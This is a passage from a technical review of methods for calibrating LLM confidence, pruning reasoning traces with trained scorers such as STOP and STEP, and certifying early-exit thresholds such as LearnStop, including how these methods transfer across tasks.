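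A model's activations can contain much better information about whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict correctness on TriviaQA. The probe is a simple linear model that reads the activations just before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, its expected calibration error was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on EntityQuestions, another factual set, compared with 0.178 and 0.529 for stated confidence. On competition maths, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy.

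Xi and colleagues then replaced the stated confidence in the model's own traces with the probe's scores and trained a model on the edited traces. This reduced the out-of-domain ECE of stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113. The out-of-domain sets, like the training set, contained only factual questions.

### Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

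$$R = z - (z - c)^2$$

If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when it states a confidence of p, where it equals p². The average reward therefore increases both when the model states its confidence more accurately and when it is right more often.

CALIBER builds on this idea by asking for confidence twice, before and after the reasoning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the two numbers need different targets. Before reasoning, the model knows only the question, so the target is the share of its sampled traces that are right, $\bar z$. Afterwards, the target is whether this particular answer is right. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

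$$R = z + \bigl[1-(c_{\text{before}}-\bar z)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(c_{\text{after}}-z)^2\bigr]$$

If two of eight traces are correct, the first target is 0.25 for all eight, and the second target is 1 for the two correct traces and 0 for the other six.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems. They then measured the confidence stated after reasoning on new maths problems, GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table gives the ECE:

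| Model | Training reward | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

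CALIBER had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than RLCR in every comparison, and training on maths clearly improved calibration on other subjects. But on SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time, so an ECE of 0.3 to 0.4 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. An operator who saw only the maths results would not have known about this overconfidence.

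On GPQA, the 7B model's confidence had a slightly worse Brier score than a constant forecast would have had. The model was right 38.2% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.246. Stating 38.2% for every answer would have given 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.236. The 30B model scored 0.205, better than the 0.244 from its equivalent constant.

RL-ARC asks for two numbers after the reasoning, one for the answer and one for the reasoning itself. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, start with the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty:

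$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_{\text{answer}} - c_{\text{reasoning}})^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,c_{\text{reasoning}}^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer therefore earns most if the two confidences are both high, and a wrong answer costs more if the model was confident in its reasoning. After training on maths, Lee and Lee tested three models on six sets of reasoning and factual questions:

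| Model | Average ECE with RLCR | Average ECE with RL-ARC | Average AUROC with RL-ARC | SimpleQA ECE with RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The gains over RLCR are consistent, but Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.54 is barely above chance. Its results on individual benchmarks suggest that its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. On GSM8K, it was right 89% of the time with an ECE of 0.25, which implies an average confidence of about 64%. On SimpleQA, it was right 13% of the time with an ECE of 0.43, which implies about 56%. Confidence that stays near 60% looks well calibrated wherever accuracy is also near 60%, as on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 61% and the ECE was only 0.04.

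Qwen3-8B's confidence did change with the task. The same calculation gives about 97% on GSM8K, where the model was right 94% of the time, and 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 11% of the time. Its confidence on SimpleQA is still far too high for an acceptance rule to rely on.

### Whether better-stated confidence helps to choose between traces

CALIBER and RL-ARC both report AUROCs that include comparisons between traces of different questions. CALIBER's 30B model had an AUROC of 0.857 on TriviaQA, but it could have achieved this by assigning higher confidence to questions it usually answers correctly.

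The reward for CALIBER's second confidence favours telling right traces from wrong ones. In the example with two right traces out of eight, stating 0.25 every time gives an average squared error of 0.19, while stating 1 for the right traces and 0 for the wrong ones gives zero. But if the model can't tell its traces apart, the best it can do is state 0.25 for all of them, which is calibrated but useless for pruning because every trace gets the same score.

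Some indirect evidence suggests that the reasoning affects the final confidence. On the out-of-domain questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by 5.0 points between the two statements when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The model may actually be checking individual traces, or its confidence may tend to rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones.

Xi and colleagues measured ranking within questions, with discouraging results. Their well-calibrated probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than ranking answers by how often they occurred. Picking the trace with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. When they trained the model to state its confidence, giving every trace of a question the same target reduced out-of-domain ECE further, from 0.113 to 0.099, even though that target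 contained no information about which trace was right.

Many traces also tie on stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that models trained with RLCR or a related method produce only a handful of distinct confidence values across responses to the same question. If 40 of 64 traces have a stated confidence of 0.9 and none has a higher one, keeping the top eight means choosing eight of those 40 at random.

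A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more encouraging. They sampled 16 outputs per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. A plain vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, was right 78.3% of the time. However, the prompt for the plain vote didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may have come from different answers rather than from the weighting.

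Stated confidence would save fewer tokens than a score computed during the reasoning, even if it ranked traces well. CALIBER's first confidence number comes before any reasoning, so it could help decide how many traces to sample for a question, but it can't reflect how any of them turns out. Its second comes after the answer, too late to stop the trace early.

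## Whether a trained scorer transfers better

A trained scorer is a small module that predicts whether a trace will end correctly. Developers fit it on traces already marked right or wrong, and it can score a new trace long before the model states any confidence. NeuralConf learned from token confidences alone, but most trained scorers read the model's internal activations, which contain much more information. A scorer can learn which internal patterns accompany right answers, whereas token confidence uses the same formula everywhere. These patterns may hold only for the training questions, though.

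### Pruning signals from inside and outside the model

Bi and colleagues classify pruning signals by where they come from and whether they involve training:

| Source of the signal | Fixed rule | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the traces | Similarity between traces, to discard near-duplicates | A separate reward model that reads the text and scores it |
| Inside the model | Token probabilities, as in DeepConf | STOP, their own method, and One-Token Verification |

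They argue that the text leaves out much of what the model computes, and that a fixed formula can't adapt to the errors of a particular task. A signal that is both internal and trained should avoid both problems. But adapting to a task's errors requires training data from that task.

### How STOP scores an unfinished trace

STOP, released in April 2026, leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. Bi and colleagues train a separate scorer for each model:

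1. The model writes 32 traces for each training question. Questions with fewer than 4 or more than 28 right answers are dropped, because they offer little to learn from.
2. Each remaining trace is cut at 2,048 tokens, which leaves a prefix.
3. The model continues each prefix 32 times. The label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, so a prefix with 24 successes gets 0.75.
4. A few special tokens go at the end of the prefix. An adapter, active only on those tokens, reads the activations already stored for the prefix, and a small classifier turns the result into a score. Training adjusts the special tokens, the adapter and the classifier until the scores match the labels.

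In use, the scores decide which eight of 64 paused traces the model finishes.

Using 32 continuations reduces noise in the labels. With only one continuation, a prefix that leads to the right answer 75% of the time would get a label of zero 25% of the time. The adapter matters more than the number of continuations. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy among the kept traces on AIME 2024 fell from 36.7% to 31.7%, slightly above the 30.1% expected from random pruning.

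Scoring takes little time, adding about 0.2 seconds to a 33-second run in one test. Preparing the labels took between 38 and 76 hours on eight H100 GPUs for each model, and an operator who switches to a different model would need a new scorer.

### Raw confidence and STOP compared

Bi and colleagues tested three DeepSeek-R1 models and GPT-OSS-20B on four maths contests and GPQA-Diamond, which makes 20 combinations. They compared average accuracy among the eight kept traces with accuracy among all 64, the level expected from random pruning. Averaging their results gives:

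| Signal | Average change on maths (16 combinations) | Average change on GPQA-Diamond (4 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between traces | −0.9 points | +0.4 points |
| Separate reward model | +0.2 points | not tested |
| Raw confidence | +0.6 points | +1.7 points |
| STOP | +3.8 points | +10.9 points |

Raw confidence beat random pruning in 14 of the 20 combinations and did worse in six, including all four maths contests with GPT-OSS-20B. The largest loss was on HMMT 2025, where accuracy fell from 48.13% to 46.25%, while STOP raised it to 52.92%. Of the 240 traces kept there (eight for each of 30 problems), 111 were right with raw confidence and 127 with STOP, compared with about 115 expected from random pruning. The other three losses for GPT-OSS-20B were under 0.3 points, so raw confidence looks uninformative for this model on maths, but not clearly misleading.

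The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepConf, which Bi and colleagues use as their example of raw confidence. Their version replaces DeepConf's token confidence with perplexity and entropy, and it uses only the first 2,048 tokens, although Fu and colleagues had found that early tokens are a poor guide. The results do show that a trained scorer can extract more from those early tokens than simple confidence measures can.

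The token savings hardly depend on the signal used to prune traces. On HMMT 2025 with GPT-OSS-20B, raw confidence saved 75.0% of tokens and STOP saved 76.3%. Finishing eight traces chosen at random would have saved about as much.

STOP's labels account for only part of its advantage over the separate reward model. When Bi and colleagues retrained that model on the same labels, its average gain on maths rose from 0.2 to 1.2 points, still well below STOP's 3.8. Reading the activations therefore seems to help, at least on questions similar to the training set.

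### GPQA is not a new task for STOP

STOP's largest gains are on GPQA-Diamond, the only test in the table outside maths. These gains don't show that the scorer transfers from maths to science, because its training set included the GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset, along with about 1,000 AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. Bi and colleagues removed the test questions themselves, so the scorer wasn't trained on their answers, but it was trained on questions with the same subjects, format and source.

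GPQA is an out-of-domain test for *CLUE* (2025), because the method compares a trace's activations with those of earlier successes and failures, all taken from AIME and another set of maths problems.

Trace length may also contribute to STOP's gains on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 4,300 tokens per trace there and 14,200 on HMMT 2025. The scorer's input therefore covered nearly half of a typical science trace but only a seventh of a typical maths trace. GPQA-Diamond was also the only benchmark where raw confidence produced a gain for this model.

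The size of the largest gain is also uncertain. In the main results, pruning raises the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 33.1% to 48.4%. But Bi and colleagues' tests of individual design choices give 41.7% for what appears to be the same set-up, which would reduce the gain from about 15 points to about nine.

The evidence of transfer between maths contests is better. The training set included AIME problems but none from HMMT or BRUMO. STOP gained an average of 4.1 points on the two AIME sets and 3.6 on HMMT and BRUMO, so its gain was only slightly smaller on contests missing from the training set.

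### Logic puzzles and a competition with tools

ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, is a real change of task for STOP. The solver must work out from a list of clues which attributes go together. Bi and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 500 puzzles of moderate difficulty. Accuracy among the kept traces rose from 73.73% to 77.23%.

This is evidence that STOP learned something useful beyond maths and science. The 3.5-point gain is smaller than the same model's average gain of 4.7 points on maths and 9.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Although the task was new, STOP had trained on the same multiple-choice format in the GPQA questions. Bi and colleagues didn't report raw confidence on ZebraLogic, so the result doesn't show that a trained scorer transfers *better* than a fixed formula.

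The second test was AIMO3, a maths competition in which models could use external tools. With GPT-OSS-120B, a system without pruning scored 39. Pruning 24 traces to eight raised the score to 42, and pruning 16 to eight raised it to 43. Although the setting was new, the subject was still maths. The competition allowed only five hours on one GPU for 50 problems, so some of the gain may have come from saving time. A comparison with random pruning would have separated that effect from the quality of the scorer's judgements, but Bi and colleagues didn't report one.

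STOP's advice on how many traces to keep is less likely to transfer than its scores. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula for the retention ratio γ:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 11{,}700 \times \frac{C^{0.46}\,L_{\text{prefix}}^{0.40}}{L_{\text{task}}^{4.55}}$$

Here C is the total token budget, L_prefix is the prefix length and L_task is the typical trace length, all in units of 1,024 tokens. They fitted the formula with one model on two benchmarks, whose typical trace lengths were about 8,650 and 11,950 tokens. With a budget of 300,000 tokens and a prefix of 2,048, the formula keeps about a third of the traces at the longer length. For traces of 20,000 tokens, it gives a γ of about 3.5, which would mean finishing more traces than the model had started. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writes even longer traces on AIME, so an operator should test several retention ratios instead of using the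 formula.

### A scorer trained only on maths

STEP provides a cleaner test of transfer because its training set contained only maths. For *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces from each model on HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023. They then tested the scorer on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), logic questions (DivLogicEval) and judging whether two programs are equivalent (EquiBench).

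The scorer is a small two-layer network. Each time the model finishes a paragraph, the scorer takes the activations from the model's final layer and outputs a probability that the trace is right. A trace's score is the average over its paragraphs so far. The training labels are simpler than STOP's, since every paragraph in a trace gets the same label, 1 if the trace is right and 0 if it is wrong, even if the mistake came at the end.

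The table gives accuracy in per cent on the three out-of-domain tasks, starting from 64 traces per question:

| Model | Task | Plain vote | DeepConf-low | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 68.1 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programs | 70.4 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Logic | 54.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Science | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Programs | 75.6 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
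| DeepSeek-8B | Logic | 44.1 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Science | 76.3 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Programs | 66.2 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Logic | 46.7 | 45.8 | 47.0 |

STEP beat the plain vote in all nine rows, by an average of 1.3 points, while DeepConf-low did worse than the plain vote in six. Some of STEP's gains are tiny, such as 0.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is less than one question. But gains in all nine rows, across three models and three quite different tasks, would be surprising if the scorer had learned nothing that applies outside maths.

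These results are weaker evidence about pruning than they seem, because STEP prunes only when the GPU runs out of memory, and then discards the trace with the lowest score. On tasks with short traces, memory seldom fills up. For Qwen3-4B on the science questions, STEP used only 5% fewer tokens than the plain vote, while DeepConf-low used 33% fewer. STEP's final vote also weights each trace by its score, and these weights probably produced most of the accuracy gain on those questions. When Liang and colleagues applied the weights to all 64 traces without pruning, accuracy was 69.2%, slightly higher than the 68.5% with pruning.

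Pruning was harder for DeepConf-low because it discarded far more traces. A fair comparison would prune the same number of traces with each score, and include random pruning. On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, Liang and colleagues found that the trained scorer ranked traces within a question better than token confidence did, even early in the trace. They tested only one model, and only on maths, so their results don't show which score ranks traces better on a new task.

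Pruning when memory is full saves time. In one test of a plain vote, waiting for memory took up about 40% of the running time. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2025, STEP took 891 seconds per problem, compared with 1,475 for DeepConf-low, even though STEP generated more tokens.

The scorer may have learned to judge traces partly by their length. On one AIME 2025 question, wrong traces from Qwen3-4B averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300. Liang and colleagues present this as a reason to stop wrong traces early. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap, since both averages come from the same question, but one question is very little evidence. If the scorer did learn to treat signs of a long trace as signs of error, it would make mistakes on a task where careful, correct work takes longer.

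### Training choices that favour short traces

One-Token Verification builds a preference for short traces into its labels. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, use a special token and an adapter, much as STOP does, but they don't sample continuations. Each trace's labels start at 0.5 and move in a straight line to 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. At token t of a trace with T tokens, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label is

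$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Suppose two traces have reached token 2,000. The first has a 60% chance of being right and will run to 16,000 tokens, and the second has a 55% chance and will run to 4,000. The average label is 0.5125 for the first and 0.525 for the second, so a scorer that had learned these labels perfectly would keep the second trace, even though it is less likely to be right.

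Zhuang and colleagues describe the preference for short correct traces as an advantage because it saves tokens, and it may well be one on contest maths. They trained and tested only on maths and left other tasks to future work. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, a vote weighted by their scores was right 83.3% of the time, against 77.8% for DeepConf and 75.4% for a plain vote.

The same experiment shows that a scorer can fail when the model changes but the subject doesn't. Weighting votes by scores from AceMath-RM-7B, a ready-made reward model for maths, lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 67.7%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of applying a general reward model to traces from a different language model.

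*HSRM* (2026) reports more successful transfer within maths. Its scorer, which also reads activations, was trained on either grade-school or competition problems and then chose the best of eight answers to olympiad problems. It did better than a small scorer that reads only text, and almost as well as a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

### Wrong traces that a correctness probe accepts

Even on the kind of questions it was trained on, a scorer can miss the traces that pruning most needs to remove. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 144,000 traces from each model on hard maths problems, and had the model continue wrong traces from many points along the way. This let them divide wrong traces into three groups:

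- In a capability gap, the model almost never reached the right answer, even starting from the bare question.
- In an unrecoverable trace, the right answer was within reach until one step, such as a sign error, after which almost every continuation failed.
- In a near miss, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, but this attempt happened to go wrong.

They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each trace's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81, and its probabilities were well calibrated. But a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 for the 8B model, so the activations added little.

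They then counted a miss whenever the probe scored a wrong trace at 0.5 or higher at the final step. For the 8B model, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of unrecoverable traces and 47% of near misses.

Pruning depends on how a score ranks traces, so a high miss rate at 0.5 doesn't by itself make the score useless. But the score also ranked wrong traces poorly, placing an unrecoverable trace above a near miss 76% of the time. A rule that ranks unfinished traces should place the near miss higher, because it might still have ended correctly.

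Training the probe differently can reverse this. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, labeling each wrong trace with the share of its continuations that succeeded. With this probe, unrecoverable traces scored higher than near misses only 40% of the time. This supports STOP's use of sampled continuations as labels. However, the two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

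The timing of mistakes also limits early pruning. In unrecoverable traces from the 8B model, the fatal step typically came three-quarters of the way through. A scorer that reads only the first 2,048 tokens of a long trace can at best estimate how likely a later mistake is.

Even with access to the whole trace, a probe trained to locate the fatal step did no better than a fixed guess for the 4B model. The probe came within two steps 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for always guessing the same fraction of the way through the trace. The probes may have been at a disadvantage, because the position of the fatal step was estimated from at most 16 continuations per point, and for about half the traces the "final step" activations came from an earlier step.

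## Moving a stopping threshold from one task to another

An early-exit threshold, like a trained scorer, may suit only the task an operator tuned it for. Statistical tests can show that the threshold loses few correct answers on that task, and Dong and colleagues measured how many it loses on others.

### Certifying a threshold

LearnStop, an early-exit rule, checks provisional answers at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 reasoning tokens. Provisional answers take 4 to 11 tokens on average. If the rule doesn't end the reasoning at a checkpoint, the model continues from there.

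Let F be 1 if full reasoning answers a question correctly, and C be 1 if the early-exit rule does. The loss on a question, L, and the lost-correct risk, R, are

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F=1 \text{ and } C=0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R = \mathbb{E}[L]$$

In the ages problem from the first section, stopping at 256 tokens gives the answer 112, so L = 1, while stopping at 512 gives the right answer, 109, so L = 0. If full reasoning gets a question wrong, L is 0 no matter where the rule stops the trace.

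LearnStop uses a logistic regression to estimate the probability that stopping now is safe, meaning L would be 0. Its eight features cover the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the provisional answer, how stable the answer has been, and how often words such as "wait" appear. The rule stops at the first checkpoint where the estimate exceeds a threshold. Dong and colleagues trained the regression on 348 to 500 labelled questions per task and chose the threshold on a separate calibration set. For each calibration question, they needed the correct answer and the result of full reasoning.

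They chose the threshold with a general method called Learn-then-Test. Suppose the target is a risk of at most 5%, and a threshold loses k of 200 calibration questions. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer losses if the true risk were exactly 5%:

$$p = \Pr\bigl[\text{Bin}(200,\,0.05) \le k\bigr]$$

If the operator accepts a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold, a threshold can pass with four losses (p = 0.026) but not five (p = 0.062). It must therefore lose no more than 2% of these questions to pass a 5% target. The gap between 2% and 5% allows for luck in the choice of questions.

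Testing many thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. To limit this risk, the operator tests the most cautious threshold first, moves to less cautious ones in order, and stops at the first failure. In an invented example, the program cuts every trace at the same token budget. Budgets of 1,024, 896, 768 and 640 tokens lose zero, two, four and six questions. The budget of 640 fails, so the operator deploys 768. A budget of 512 might have lost only four questions by luck, but the operator never tests it. The operator can deploy an unsafe budget only if the longest unsafe budget passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

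Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It picks the loosest threshold λ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the target and n the number of calibration questions. With 200 questions and a 5% target, it accepts nine losses instead of four. It keeps the risk below 5% on average over all the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn, while Learn-then-Test limits the chance that the threshold actually deployed has a risk above 5%.

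Conformal risk control also requires that loosening the threshold never turns a loss back into a success. Early exit can violate this. If a provisional answer is right at 512 tokens, wrong at 768 and right at the end, stopping at 768 gives a wrong answer, but a looser threshold that stops at 512 gives a right one. Learn-then-Test doesn't have this requirement.

Guarantees for a stopping threshold hold only if later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and the model generates traces and provisional answers in the same way throughout.

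### Savings on the original task

Dong and colleagues compared LearnStop with a fixed token budget certified to the same 5% target. They used four models and five benchmarks, in 15 combinations. They also certified rules that use a single signal, such as confidence in the provisional answer or the number of identical answers in a row. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved in four of the combinations:

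| Model and task | Fixed budget | Single-signal rules | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K (school maths) | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 (competition maths) | 13.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 4.0 | 2.1 | 11.0 |

The single-signal rules saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong provisional answer, only a very strict threshold can meet a 5% target, and such a threshold rarely stops a trace early.

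How much the confidence features helped also depended on the task. Removing them from LearnStop reduced its savings by an average of 9.7 percentage points for the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro, removing them increased the savings for all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points.

The fixed budget did well on MMLU-Pro partly because, even with full reasoning, models answer 18% to 41% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the model. The budget shortens every long trace on those incorrectly answered questions without risking a correct answer. LearnStop also saved tokens on them, but fewer.

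### Using the same rule on another task

Dong and colleagues tuned each rule on one task and applied it unchanged to another with the same model. Qwen3-8B ran on five tasks, which gives 20 ordered pairs. Qwen3-32B ran on four tasks, and two DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ran on three each, bringing the total across all four models to 44 pairs. They repeated the calibration on 50 random halves of each task's questions and averaged the results.

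On the original task, the average risk was never above 3.4% for the fixed budget or 3.6% for LearnStop. On a different task, each rule exceeded the 5% target in 18 of the 44 pairs. The table gives the lost-correct risk for Qwen3-8B in per cent, with the fixed budget before the slash and LearnStop after it:

| Tuned on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | AQuA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
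| GSM8K | 3.2 / 3.6 | 22.6 / 21.6 | 13.0 / 15.2 | 7.9 / 17.8 | 26.3 / 27.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 9.8 / 5.3 |
| AQuA | 0.4 / 1.1 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

Rules tuned on GSM8K failed on every other task, while those tuned on MATH-500 stayed below 5% everywhere. The tasks differ mainly in trace length. Qwen3-8B averages about 1,460 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, 2,560 on AQuA, 3,060 on MMLU-Pro, 4,310 on MATH-500 and 6,810 on GPQA-Diamond.

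Across all four models, 22 of the pairs go from a task with shorter traces to one with longer traces. The fixed budget exceeded the target in 17 of these pairs, and LearnStop exceeded it in 16. In the 22 pairs that go in the opposite direction, the fixed budget exceeded the target in one and LearnStop in two.

Stopping rules tuned on GSM8K stopped too early on MATH-500. With Qwen3-8B, a token budget tuned on GSM8K cut 70.9% of the tokens on MATH-500, leaving about 1,250 per question, and LearnStop tuned on GSM8K cut 74.1%. When tuned on MATH-500, the two rules cut only 13.7% and 25.2%, respectively. The transferred rules stopped many traces before the model had reached the right answer, and lost the right answer on more than a fifth of all questions.

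The worst case was the same move, from GSM8K to MATH-500, with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The fixed budget lost 50.8% of the questions and LearnStop lost 45.0%. This model reasons for an average of 189 tokens on GSM8K and 2,767 on MATH-500. With full reasoning, it answers 88% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, so the fixed budget lost more than half of those correct answers.

Moving a threshold from a task with long traces to one with short traces wastes tokens instead. In those 22 pairs, the transferred fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while one tuned on the new task would have saved 24.3%. For LearnStop, the savings were 14.8% and 28.0%.

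The lost-correct risk also understates the harm on hard tasks, because it is a share of all questions, including those that full reasoning gets wrong. With the budget tuned on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost correct answers on 22.6% of MATH-500 questions and 26.3% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Full reasoning gets 92% of the MATH-500 questions right but only 61% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, so the budget lost about a quarter of the correct answers on MATH-500 and 43% of them on GPQA-Diamond.

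LearnStop can respond to each question, but it was no safer than a fixed budget. The tie at 18 pairs makes it look slightly safer than it was. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, LearnStop found no worthwhile stopping rule on GSM8K and fell back to full reasoning, so it lost no questions when transferred to the other two tasks. The fixed budget lost 37.8% and 32.8% of questions in those two pairs.

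Length doesn't explain every failure. GSM8K and AQuA both consist of maths word problems, but AQuA's are multiple-choice. In the move from GSM8K to AQuA with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop lost 17.8% of questions and the fixed budget lost 7.9%. One possible reason is that the model appears confident and settled on an option letter earlier than on a calculated number. The classifier was trained only on numerical answers, so it may have treated these early letters as final.

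### Changing the threshold and keeping the classifier

Recalibration, which repeats the certification on labelled questions from the new task, brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs. The highest averages were again 3.4% for the fixed budget and 3.6% for LearnStop. For this test, LearnStop kept the classifier trained on the old task and changed only its threshold.

The fixed budget has nothing to retrain, so recalibration also restored its full savings. For LearnStop, the results depended on the model:

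| Tokens saved on the new task | Fixed budget, recalibrated | LearnStop, new threshold only | LearnStop, retrained as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models (32 pairs) | 21.1% | 23.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 models (12 pairs) | 19.4% | 8.2% | 14.3% |

With Qwen3, the old classifier still gave useful information about when to stop, but its old threshold was often unsafe. With the DeepSeek-R1 models, even a retrained classifier saved less than a fixed budget.

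In a related test, Dong and colleagues trained the classifier on all tasks but one, then set its threshold and tested it on the remaining task. In seven of 15 combinations, savings were within three percentage points of those from a classifier trained on the task itself. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, savings fell from 19.2% to 4.6%. Setting a new threshold can restore control of the risk, but it doesn't make the score more informative.

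Token savings do not show whether a threshold is safe. Across the 44 pairs, the fixed budgets saved 31.1% of tokens when left unchanged and 20.7% when recalibrated, but part of the extra saving came from stopping too soon.

### Thresholds with a wider safety margin

Some thresholds have still worked after a change of task. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds for each trace. The method stops the trace at the upper threshold when confidence in the provisional answer is high, and abandons the question at the lower one if confidence isn't rising fast enough. Stopping at the upper threshold counts as a loss whenever the provisional answer is wrong, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. At the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining provisional answers that would have been right.

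To allow for luck, Wang and colleagues add a correction to the risk measured on n validation questions:

$$\text{adjusted risk} = \text{measured risk} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true risk is higher than the adjusted one. In tests with Qwen3-8B that moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the corrected thresholds kept the risk below the target, while uncorrected thresholds let it rise far above the target.

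The correction is large enough to absorb some of the increase in risk from a change of task, though it wasn't designed to. With 50 validation questions and δ = 0.05, it comes to 17 percentage points. A threshold therefore meets a 20% target only if its measured risk is at most 2.7%, which allows one full loss in the 50 questions. Even if the risk rose fivefold on a new task, it would probably still be below 20%.

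That margin reduces the savings. When Dong and colleagues tried the same kind of correction in place of their exact binomial test, with a 5% target, LearnStop's average savings fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

In Conformal Thinking, Wang and colleagues tuned thresholds on questions with short traces and tested them on questions with long ones. At the upper threshold, the correction limited the excess risk for every signal except the number of tokens, which amounts to a fixed budget. This exception agrees with the failures Dong and colleagues found. The lower threshold wasn't robust to the change in length.

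Its formula shows why. The lower threshold rises with the number of tokens ω that the model has written:

$$\lambda_-(\omega) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega - sB)}}$$

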